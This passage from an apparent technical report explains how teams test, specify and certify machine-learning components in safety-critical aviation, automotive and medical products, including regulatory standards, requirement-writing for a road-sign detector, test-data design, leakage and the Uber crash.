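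Mailach and Siegmund conclude that the causes too often lie in the organisation and that better tools may only relieve the symptoms. Their sampling favoured that conclusion, because they chose the first half of their recordings by searching for the word "team" and keeping those about social and organisational challenges. But Mink and colleagues found the same organisational gap in interviews about security. Only one of their 21 participants reported a team responsible for defending models against adversarial inputs. Several others assigned the job to the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company.

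Unclear ownership is the weakest reason for not testing a safety-critical product, because a manager can fix it by naming a person who must approve the test results before release. That person needs the authority to refuse and enough knowledge to understand the results. The speakers Mailach and Siegmund studied recommended mixed teams, or pairing data scientists with engineers, so that each side learns what the other needs to check.

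### The belief that a good held-out score is enough

Few people give this as a reason for skipping tests, because those who believe it think they have already tested the model. Cannavale and colleagues describe it as a common habit but do not measure it. The closest evidence comes from Mink and colleagues, who found that only one of their participants had deliberately checked a model for weakness to adversarial inputs before release. The others judged their models by standard measures of accuracy, sometimes after trying a few awkward inputs by hand. One offered a treat to any colleague who could break his team's model.

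Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial attacks on models, so many had not made a decision against further tests. Others knew of the attacks but misunderstood the danger. An attacker can often construct a misleading input just by sending inputs to a model and observing its answers. One participant thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems, even though the company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet. Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing website and do not generalise from their sample, which included few people working on safety-critical products, so the interviews are better evidence of how teams come to omit tests than of how often they do.

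Two cases show how a good score can mislead. A speaker in Mailach and Siegmund's recordings described a developer whose model predicted well until it went live. The developer later discovered by chance that the training data had come from only one of several streams. A held-out set drawn from that stream would also have lacked data from the others. In the other case, an engineer told Shankar and colleagues that someone had swapped two variables when changing a training program. Training accuracy was high, and a colleague found the mistake only by reading the code.

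### The belief that only production reveals behaviour

The engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues make a much better case for limited testing before release. Conditions in live use keep changing, so a fixed test set gradually stops representing them. Some important results, such as whether customers subscribe to a service, do not exist until people use the product. Faults are also hard to list in advance, because most of those the engineers described were specific to one system. For example, the developer of one language model had forgotten to remove apostrophes from the text.

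Their companies managed the risk by releasing a new model to a few customers first and watching the results before releasing it more widely. Many kept an older or simpler model ready as a replacement. When the live model failed, engineers added similar examples to the test data so that later versions would be tested on them. For a product that recommends films or places advertisements, this is probably better than months of preparation, because a bad recommendation does little harm and an hour of live use may provide more relevant evidence than any test set.

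These engineers still checked each model on stored data before customers saw it, and used production to find what those checks had missed. Many organisations that rely on production do less. Five of the papers in Nahar's review report that teams often fail to test or monitor their live models, and 15 report that teams do not think seriously about monitoring or later changes until after launch.

Live testing also depends on someone noticing the error, and a model usually doesn't crash when it gives a wrong answer. Nineteen of the 30 practitioners surveyed by Abdelkader and colleagues listed such silent failures among their main problems in production. Nineteen, not necessarily the same people, relied on users to tell them when a model was going wrong, while 16 used monitoring tools. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues about always learning at least two weeks late whether predictions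 had been right. Automatic alarms can be faster, but another engineer estimated that 90% of them needed no immediate action, and people who receive many false alarms begin to ignore them.

The argument fails where the first error can injure someone. Installing a new detector in one car out of a hundred exposes fewer people to a fault, but the first missed stop sign may still kill one of them. The company can restore the old detector within minutes, but that won't undo the collision. In a film service, the first bad recommendation provides useful information and does almost no harm. The carmaker has to get the same information from recorded drives, simulation or a test track.

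A company can also run the new detector in ordinary traffic without connecting it to the brakes, and compare its output with what the driver did. This answers much of the argument for testing in production, because the detector is exposed to real roads and weather while a person still controls the car. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge earlier research showing that some products need extensive simulation before release for safety reasons. Live monitoring is still needed after release because some faults will get through, but it cannot replace the earlier tests.

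### Technical limits, costs and incentives

The missing specification and the missing oracle are technical limits on what any test of a sign detector can establish, no matter how much money the developer has. Engineers can respond by making narrower claims about the detector and by designing the rest of the car to cope with its mistakes.

Labelling, computing, specialist staff and fitting a tool into existing software all cost money. A company can solve these problems by spending more, or avoid some of them by selling the product for use in fewer conditions. A larger budget may not change deadlines, rewards for speed or unclear ownership, because these are problems of incentive. A team with thousands of labelled pictures of foggy roads may still skip the fog test if its manager is judged only on the release date.

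Each of the two beliefs has more than one cause. Teams trust the held-out score largely because they lack knowledge, which training can correct, but they also have little reason to question a score that lets them finish on time. The case for testing in production rests partly on a real technical limit, since no test set contains everything that will happen on the road. It also appeals to companies because users then find many of the faults that companies would otherwise have to pay testers to find.

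None of these studies can show which group of reasons does most to prevent testing. Cannavale and colleagues asked respondents to rate mainly technical difficulties, and Mailach and Siegmund looked for organisational ones, so their findings reflect what they asked about. The question is easier to answer within a single company. If a team says it has no pictures of signs in fog, a manager can ask what it would cost to collect them. A definite price would mean the obstacle is cost, but if the company has the money and nobody has asked for it, the obstacle is probably incentives.

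## What aviation, road and medical rules require

A manager whose bonus depends on the release date has little reason to pay for a fog test unless a regulator can block the sale without one. To find out what evidence it must provide, a team first checks which law covers the finished product. An image classifier comes under aviation law in a cockpit, vehicle law in a car and medical-device law in a scanner. The team then works out how badly a wrong output could hurt someone, and a technical standard lists the tasks required for that level of severity. If no standard suits a learned model, the team has to agree on the evidence with the regulator, preferably before it builds anything.

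Laws and standards differ in legal force. For large aeroplanes, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes certification regulations that set broad objectives for every system on board, and industry standards that detail practices the authorities accept as a way to meet those objectives. A company may propose another method, but it must persuade the authority that the method is as good, so a voluntary standard can be hard to avoid in practice.

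In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that applicants describe six things before discussing a detailed route to approval: the system's intended function, its operating limits, the human's role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring the system in use.

### Assurance levels in aviation software

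DO-178C is the standard for software in civil aircraft. Safety engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed. The worst outcome sets the design assurance level, from E (least strict) to A (most strict), and the level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage the tests must reach |
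|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

At level A, engineers write tests for every requirement, with both normal and abnormal inputs, and measure which parts of the code those tests run. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose, and the team must find out which. For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

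The strictest measure of coverage at level A is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose a program brakes only if a stop sign is present, is close and applies to the car's own lane. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions are true and the program brakes. In each of the other three, a different single condition is false and the program does not brake. With ten conditions joined in this way, 11 tests can be enough, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

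An assurance level measures how carefully people have worked. Under European and US guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but meeting all 71 objectives does not show that the software reaches that rate. For ordinary software, engineers accept careful work as a substitute for proof of the failure rate, because they are looking for human mistakes, which careful people can find and remove. A learned model will still make some errors even if everyone works perfectly, so the level alone provides weaker assurance.

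A system's design can also lower the level that each part needs. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a research exercise, applied DO-178C at level C to a system that reads runway signs. The system uses two networks of different design so that one might catch the other's mistakes. In ordinary software, low-level requirements describe the design in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. The researchers treated the trained networks as the low-level requirements and tested them to show that they met the higher-level requirements. They could not trace the networks' contents back to those higher-level requirements, and they found no relevant measure of coverage. The difficulty would be greater at level A, which relies most heavily on coverage.

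### What European guidance adds for learned models

To fill such gaps, EASA published a 283-page concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Its central idea is learning assurance, which means planned steps to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough, including on inputs not used in training. The steps add a second V, for data and training, to the V-model that engineers already use, forming a W-shaped diagram.

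*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, summarises the objectives. The first group concerns data. The developer has to define complete, accurate and correctly labelled data for the conditions in which the system will operate, then check each dataset against that definition. Records must let an auditor trace any version of the model back through its training runs to the raw data. Software tools used for this work may need approval too. EASA would exempt a tool if someone fully and independently checks its output. A tool that labels pictures of signs automatically, with nobody reviewing the labels, would need qualification to a level that matches the risk.

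The developer must also give a generalisation bound, which is a limit, at a stated confidence, on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the data used to measure it. A simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory. If the test images are independent of one another and of the training, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

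where n is the number of images. For a detector that gets 2% of 10,000 images wrong, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3.2%. The calculation fails if the images come from other conditions than those of real use, or if thousands of them are neighbouring frames from the same few drives. Bounds that developers calculate from the training data and the complexity of the network don't need a separate test set, but for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. EASA has funded a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods.

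Robustness is a separate objective. The developer has to test the model under small disturbances and under adverse and abnormal conditions, using datasets independent of the training data.

The last addition concerns the computer on the aircraft. Developers usually train a model on powerful machines that store its learned numbers with high precision, then convert it for a smaller processor, often by rounding those numbers. Rounding can lower the model's score for a faint sign from just above the detection threshold to just below it. EASA therefore expects the developer to document every conversion and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. One way is to run the same pictures through both versions and compare each answer. If the processor later changes, the developer must reassess which evidence still holds.

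EASA has said that it will at first accept only applications with no learned component at assurance level A or B, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the reasons are the industry's limited experience with these models and the lack of accepted ways to assure them. EASA also does not relax its requirements for networks that are only a small part of a larger system. The assurance levels are separate from EASA's numbered AI levels, which describe how much a human remains involved, from assistance at level 1 to advanced automation at level 3. An advisory system at AI level 1 can still need assurance at level B if following bad advice would put pilots in serious danger.

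The third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to level 3 systems, which may operate with no human present. Turning guidance into rules takes longer. EASA published its first proposal for detailed AI specifications in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal, applying the general framework to each area of aviation, was still to come.

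### A joint standard that is still a draft

European and US standards bodies are writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, so that a company can prepare one set of evidence for both regulators. The first issue is limited to supervised models that do not adapt in service, at level C or below, according to the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, the developer cannot use the standard.

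The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so developers had no published version to follow in early December. The worked use cases and other supporting documents are due in June 2027.

The first issue of the standard also leaves out deliberate attacks. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) had called it imperative to include cybersecurity from the start, but the committee put information security out of scope and planned a separate report. A developer could follow the standard exactly and still have no evidence of how a model responds to adversarial inputs.

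The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has a different objection. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how people develop a model and too little on the model they finally install. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence:

- how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
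- its expected error when it makes predictions
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA's concern is reasonable, because a team can follow a good process and still train a poor model. Tests of the installed model would show this, as well as errors introduced when the model was converted for installation. But no test set is large enough to reveal every weakness, so an assessor also needs to know how the developers chose the data.

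### The Collins Aerospace cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, has taken a learned model through the US certification process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, told a conference panel that the function was not a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path itself (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year.

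The function is at level D, because it only makes recommendations and a pilot decides whether to follow them. Collins began with a white paper describing the network, its operating conditions, the training data and how engineers collected and prepared them, and test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements of an advisory function. Collins and the FAA then agreed how this evidence would satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the document it uses to settle questions that its rules do not yet answer. The network does not learn in flight, and it had to meet the usual assurance requirements for level D.

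Darren Cofer, who described the case with two co-authors, works for Collins. The FAA approved only a way of showing compliance, and the three do not report that any aircraft is flying with the network. The case also avoided the hardest problems, both of which a road-sign detector would face. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, so nobody had to find a substitute for it. An older algorithm can calculate the same kind of recommendation, so engineers could use it as a test oracle for any flight they simulate.

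The FAA is also looking at a less prescriptive method for harder cases. In a technical report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues study an assistant that helps align an aircraft with the runway. They build an explicit argument that the system is safe and use it to look for failures specific to learned models, instead of working through a fixed list of objectives as in DO-178C. Carmakers are more used to this kind of argument.

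### Faults, insufficient performance and the safety case in cars

The car industry has one standard for cases where a car misses a stop sign because something in it has broken, and another for cases where everything is working but the detector isn't good enough.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a loose camera cable, a corrupted memory chip or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (up to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (up to 3). If a hazard rates at least 1 on each scale, the total sets its automotive safety integrity level, from A for a total of 7 to D, the strictest, for 10. Unlike the aviation levels, which depend on severity, these levels also take frequency into account. A missed stop sign in a driverless car could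 plausibly score 10. The display that Colin Barnden ignored on a British motorway would score much less, because a driver can easily overrule it.

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, low sun behind a sign may hide it from a working camera. Engineers look for such triggering conditions and sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with known hazards by redesigning the system or barring it from driving in certain conditions. They must look for unknown hazards using simulation, test tracks and long drives on public roads. The standard sets no universal figure for acceptable risk, so each company must justify its own.

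The two are hard to tell apart in a learned model. If someone mislabels a thousand training pictures, the resulting detector runs exactly as its developers trained it, yet a person has made an error. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to components that use AI. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO uses to publish guidance before it has agreed on a full international standard. Teams that follow it set safety requirements for the component and its data, look for the causes of errors throughout development, and assemble the evidence into an argument. Hawkins's guide for BSI works through these steps for a sign detector.

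UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, centers on the safety case. The developer of an autonomous vehicle must define "safe enough", divide the claim that the vehicle meets that definition into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. For the sign detector, a claim that the car stops at stop signs might rest on claims about detection range, braking distance and what happens when the camera is dirty. The standard lists many topics, including the training data, that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. The developer must also choose measurements that would reveal errors in the argument once cars are on the road.

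UL 4600 does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks, so it suits new technology better than a fixed checklist does. It also means a company could write a persuasive safety case around weak thresholds. Much therefore depends on whether the assessor is competent and free to reject the case.

None of these four documents is law. In the European Union, carmakers need an authority's approval before they sell a new type of vehicle, and the rules for fully automated vehicles require safety documentation and audits as well as tests. US federal law lets carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards without prior approval, although the government can order a recall.

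### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and reviews most devices that use AI before sale. Regulations require manufacturers to run a quality system, which includes checking the design. The agency's guidance documents describe what it would like to see in an application. They aren't binding, but a company that departs from them should expect to explain why.

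The FDA's guidance on the whole life of AI-enabled device software deals most directly with testing. The agency published it as a draft in January 2025, so its recommendations are only proposals, and a manufacturer should check for a final version before relying on it. The draft recommends test data that are independent of the training data and representative of the patients the device will be used on. It also recommends reporting results, with confidence intervals, for subgroups defined by factors such as age, sex or type of scanner. Under the draft, a company should also explain how it established the right answer for each case and how uncertain that answer is. If three radiologists disagree about a scan, an accuracy figure that treats the majority view as certain will look more precise than it is.

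In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on approving changes in advance, under a power that Congress had granted two years earlier. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan in three parts with its application. The first part describes the intended changes, such as retraining a detector of lung tumours on images from a new brand of scanner. The second is a protocol that sets the data, retraining method, tests and pass marks for each change. The third assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release a new version without another application if the version follows the protocol, passes its tests and makes only the changes the plan describes.

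The plan makes a company set its pass marks before it sees the new model's results, and the device can improve without waiting for another review. But a protocol depends on people foreseeing what could go wrong. If nobody thought to include children in the tests for the new scanner, a version that works poorly on children could pass. Aviation has no comparable plan for learned models. On the panel that Evans reported, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation called safe updating "the next big question" and said regulators and industry would have to define the mechanism together.

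### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems across many sectors, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the supporting standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

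Medical devices fall into the second group if an outside body must assess them before sale. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) also lists toys, lifts and watercraft. The European Commission may remove overlapping duties where the law covering a type of product already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

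The Act mostly does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, and the amendment extended this treatment to machinery. The Act's requirements are meant to be applied to these products through each sector's own rules. Aviation rule-makers must take the requirements "into account", which lets EASA adapt them, while the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The duties of a company that makes a road-sign detector will therefore come from vehicle law, even though the Act classes many such systems as high-risk.

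### Which documents bind, and which uses escape them

| Document | Legal effect | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Accepted way to comply with aviation law | In use |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | None yet | Draft |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Second issue published, third proposed |
| EASA's AI specifications | None until adopted | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Voluntary | Published |
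| FDA guidance on advance changes | Recommendations | Final |
| FDA guidance on AI over a device's life | Recommendations | Issued as a draft in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Advice can become binding in a particular project. EASA already writes objectives from its concept paper into the special conditions for individual applicants. A carmaker can require a supplier to follow ISO 26262 by contract. After a crash, a court may ask why a company ignored a standard that its competitors followed.

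Some uses that can injure people fall outside these rules. Regulators decide whether software is a medical device mainly by the purpose its maker claims for it, so a general chatbot not sold for medical use may answer a question about a drug dose without having gone through a device review. US law also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the reasons for its recommendations themselves and it does not analyse medical images. A hospital may therefore be the first organisation to test such a tool on patients' records. The AI Act exempts military systems, and civil aviation standards do not cover them either.

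The amended Act also exempts some older systems. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could give a manufacturer a reason not to retrain an old detector, even when retraining would make it safer. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

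Under the amendment, a component has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that sends lifts to busy floors has no safety function, unlike one that stops the doors closing on a passenger. But the Act also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety, whatever its maker intended, so a company that wants to call its model a convenience feature still has to work out what happens when the model is wrong.

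## Writing testable requirements and building the test data

Once a company knows what could happen when its model is wrong, it has to decide how often it can let that happen. In the BSI guide, Hawkins follows ISO/PAS 8800 to write three requirements for the road-sign detector that address the danger of missing stop signs or detecting ones that aren't there. All three need more work before anyone can test against them.

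### From missed signs to missed frames

Safety engineers start by deciding how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving. Hawkins does not specify a number. Suppose the engineers allow one missed sign in a million miles, and the car encounters 500 stop signs every 1,000 miles. It may then miss only one in 500,000 signs.

The detector doesn't have to achieve this alone. If the car also carries a map that lacks one stop sign in 500, and the gaps in the map are independent of the detector's mistakes, the detector is allowed to miss one sign in 1,000.

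The engineers then work out how early the detector must recognise a sign. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 63 metres from 70 km/h. Suppose the sign first becomes visible at 80 metres and the detector processes 16 frames a second, the rate Mishra and colleagues measured in a moving car. The detector then has about 55 frames to recognise the sign at 50 km/h, but only 14 at 70 km/h. From 80 km/h the car needs 82 metres, so it has to brake harder even if the detector recognises the sign immediately.

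Hawkins's first requirement is that the model must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct place, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. A detector could meet this requirement and still miss some signs, such as faded ones, in every frame. If it always found 95 signs out of 100 and never found the other five, a car relying on it would drive past 25 stop signs in every 1,000 miles. The requirement would be ample if each miss were independent of the others, because the detector would then almost never miss the same sign 14 times in a row.

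The requirement therefore needs a second limit that counts signs instead of frames. For example, the detector might be allowed to miss at most one sign in 1,000, where a sign counts as missed if the detector reports it in fewer than five frames before the car reaches the last point at which it can brake gently. The testers also need a rule for frames in which a lorry hides some or all of the sign. They could count only frames in which at least half of the sign is visible.

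### A limit on false detections that has two meanings

The second requirement is that, where there is no stop sign on the car's path, the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of these frames. But the sentence could also mean that the probability of a false detection must not exceed 99%, in which case a detector that reported a nonexistent stop sign in 98 frames out of 100 would pass. A programmer might even read the 99% as a threshold on the confidence score that the model attaches to each detection, and ignore every false detection with a lower score.

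Even the sensible reading leaves a problem. At 16 frames a second, the detector processes 57,600 frames an hour, so a 1% limit allows 576 false detections. They may do no harm if they are scattered, because the decision software can wait for several detections before it brakes. If an advertising board fools the detector for two seconds, the car may stop in traffic. A testable version would limit both kinds of error:

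- In frames from the operational design domain with no stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres, the model reports one in fewer than 1% of frames. A report counts if its confidence score reaches the threshold fixed for release.
- The model makes such a false report in five or more consecutive frames no more than once in 10,000 miles.

The numbers in the second part are only examples. The frame count should match the number of detections the decision software needs before it brakes, and the mileage should come from the hazard analysis.

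### Position, and the trouble with a combined score

Hawkins's third requirement is for the system to place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. It has a clear unit but no pass rate, so the system would fail it with a single error of 1.3 metres. Engineers need to specify what share of detections must be this accurate, and at what distance from the car.

The engineers also have to relate metres to the model's output, a box drawn on an image. Testers usually score a box by its intersection over union, the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The engineers must show how much overlap corresponds to 1.2 metres on the road, and that amount changes with distance.

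Hawkins combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, but a model can meet this while failing one of the original three. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs, locates each one perfectly and never reports a false one. Its average precision for stop signs is 0.90, so it passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. Hawkins says that engineers must justify the threshold against all three requirements. It is simpler to test each requirement separately and use the combined score only to compare candidate models.

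### Requirements beyond accuracy

All three stop-sign requirements concern the detector's accuracy, which is typical. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations and found that the requirements given to model developers rarely covered more than accuracy and data security. At 13 of the organisations, teams built the model first and the product around it, so the model's existing capabilities tended to shape the requirements.

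*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 qualities that a team can work through when it writes requirements, including robustness, response time, use of computing resources and repeatability. The researchers collected 163 candidates from three international standards and two earlier studies, merged the duplicates, and kept those that a developer can test on the model and its data-handling software without the rest of the product.

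They also asked which properties of the whole system place demands on the model. For example, the programs in a car must share a computer without slowing each other down. Nobody can test this on the detector alone, but it leads to a requirement that the detector's developers can test, such as processing each frame within 62 milliseconds in a fixed amount of memory. Before release, a timing test on the car's computer with the other software running would reveal a slowdown like the one Mishra and colleagues found on the road.

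All 22 practitioners in a survey agreed that considering such qualities would expose more problems early. The survey collected only the opinions of an invited group, and Lewis and colleagues have not yet studied whether teams that use the list write better requirements. Some of the list's definitions are also too loose to test. The entry on health and safety covers risks to the system's users, which would leave out a pedestrian in front of the car.

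### From operating conditions to test conditions

Hawkins lists six conditions under which the detector must keep its score. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare is absent or comes from one of three angles. Background light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden each have three levels. A team has to define these levels with measurements, such as millimetres of rain per hour or visibility in metres, or two people will sort the same picture into different groups.

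The six conditions produce 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins asks for samples of every viable one. Thirty pictures of each combination would total 51,840, almost as many as in the whole German collection in the example, which has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. If those images were divided equally among the types, about 1,200 would show stop signs, which is less than one per combination.

A team can manage this by setting a high minimum number of pictures for each level of each condition, and a lower one for each pair of levels, such as heavy rain with darkness. There are only 183 pairs, and every picture counts towards 15 of them. The team can set a separate minimum for each larger combination that experts consider dangerous. The right minimum depends on the error rate the team needs to demonstrate. It should be a number of different signs, because many frames of one sign add little.

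Hawkins's collection had too few pictures of heavy rain, so the example adds artificial ones. A mathematical model adds fog, generative AI adds rain and glare, and people check a random sample. Testers should report results for real and artificial pictures separately, because a detector trained on one program's imitation of rain may do well on test pictures from the same program and still fail in a real storm.

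The pictures must also match the country where the car will drive. In Hawkins's example that is Britain, so signs that don't exist there are removed. The collection still lacks signs found only in Britain. And because the British drive on the left, most signs, even those with a familiar shape like stop signs, will appear on the opposite side of the picture from those in the collection.

If the detector fails in some conditions, engineers can improve it or narrow the operational design domain. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 only up to the halfway point on a scale of artificial haze. The carmaker could bar the car from driving itself in thicker fog, but it would first have to work out how many metres of visibility that point corresponds to and how the car will detect when visibility has fallen that far.

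### Why practitioners struggle to specify data and monitors

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Eight came from five companies that build critical systems, mainly for vehicles and telecommunications, and two were academics who had worked in industry. Six described a lack of requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One developer's team had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions", and the developer asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should be collected in darkness, rain and snow.

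Three interviewees blamed an unclear design domain. Five said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine-learning models. ISO/PAS 8800 has since added requirements for data, but a team still has to decide for itself how many pictures to take at night.

Five interviewees struggled to define what a runtime monitor should measure and when it should react. Many monitors rely on the model's confidence score, but a model can give a wrong prediction a high score. Some teams could not inspect the model to find out why it failed, in one case because the supplier would not reveal the details. A monitor also has to run on the car's limited computing power, and it can reject correct detections along with false ones.

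Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence scores to measured performance. Testers of the sign detector could count how many of the detections with a score of about 0.95 are correct. If only 80% are, a monitor that relies on this score is unsafe. They also recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, because some companies leave safety almost entirely to the monitor. For fog, the monitor could be required to raise an alarm within one second of visibility falling below the limit, in 99% of cases, with no more than one false alarm in 100 miles.

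Ten interviews cannot show how common these difficulties are, and contacts at the companies helped choose the interviewees. But the complaints are specific enough for another team to check whether it has the same gaps.

### Checking the labels

Labellers need written rules too. Hawkins requires each box to contain the entire sign, even the part behind a branch, and has staff trained on this before they start. Someone then checks a random sample of their work. One practitioner told Nahar, Zhou and colleagues that different labelling companies had disagreed widely when given the same unclear specification. A team can find and fix unclear rules early by having two people label the same few hundred pictures independently and rewriting the rules wherever their labels differ.

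Label errors limit what a test can show. Suppose labellers overlook a real stop sign in one of every 200 frames they mark as having none. A detector that correctly finds those signs will appear to make false detections in 0.5% of those frames, which is half of the 1% allowed. Rechecking the frames where the detector and the labellers disagree would correct these errors but would not catch signs that both missed, so the team also needs to recheck a random sample of frames.

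### Keeping the test set separate from training

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during development, so the test no longer measures how the model handles new data. It can happen even when the training and test sets have no pictures in common.

Suppose a car filming at 16 frames a second approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h. It records about 92 frames of the sign over the last 80 metres. If the developers randomly assign 20% of all frames to the test set, about 18 of these go into the test set and the other 74 into training. Almost every test frame then has a training frame taken less than a metre away, showing the same sign in the same light with the same tree behind it. The detector might score 98% on this test but 89% on roads it has never seen.

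To prevent this, the developers should put each drive entirely into one set. If several drives pass the same sign, they should divide the data by location. A hospital would keep all of one patient's records in one set for the same reason. Hawkins's example sets aside 20% of the images of each type of sign but has no rule about keeping drives together, so a team that copied it could make this mistake.

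Choosing between models also causes leakage. In the example, developers train many candidates and use the internal test data to pick one. The chosen model's score is probably a little too high, because some of its advantage on those pictures is luck. The separate verification set in Hawkins's approach avoids this. It stays useful only if the developers rarely see the results, because each time they study the errors and adjust the model, they fit it more closely to that set.

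A model built on someone else's network may already have been trained on the test data. Hawkins's developers start with a network trained for a self-driving truck, so they would need to check which roads the truck's cameras had filmed. A company that buys a model may be unable to find out what data it was trained on.

### How a good average hides a failing group

The following invented figures show how a detector could perform on 10,000 frames with a visible stop sign, when the requirement is to detect the sign in 95% of them.

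| Condition | Frames | Signs detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 7,880 | 98.5% |
| Rainy day | 1,200 | 1,140 | 95.0% |
| Clear night | 600 | 552 | 92.0% |
| Rainy night | 200 | 120 | 60.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,692 | 96.9% |

Frames from rainy nights make up only 2% of the test set, so the detector passes on average even though it misses the sign in 40% of them. If a car drove only at night, and in rain half the time, the detector would detect the sign in 76% of frames.

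If the 95% limit applied to every group, this detector would fail on both kinds of night. The company should name the groups and their pass marks before the test. Otherwise, a team under pressure can dismiss a bad result as an unusual case, or merge rainy nights with rainy days to get a better result of 90%.

### A requirement that was missing: the Uber crash

A test covers only the situations someone thought to include. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Investigators wrote that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

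The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that the software predicted where an object would go partly from a goal it assigned to that type of object, such as following the lane. It did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

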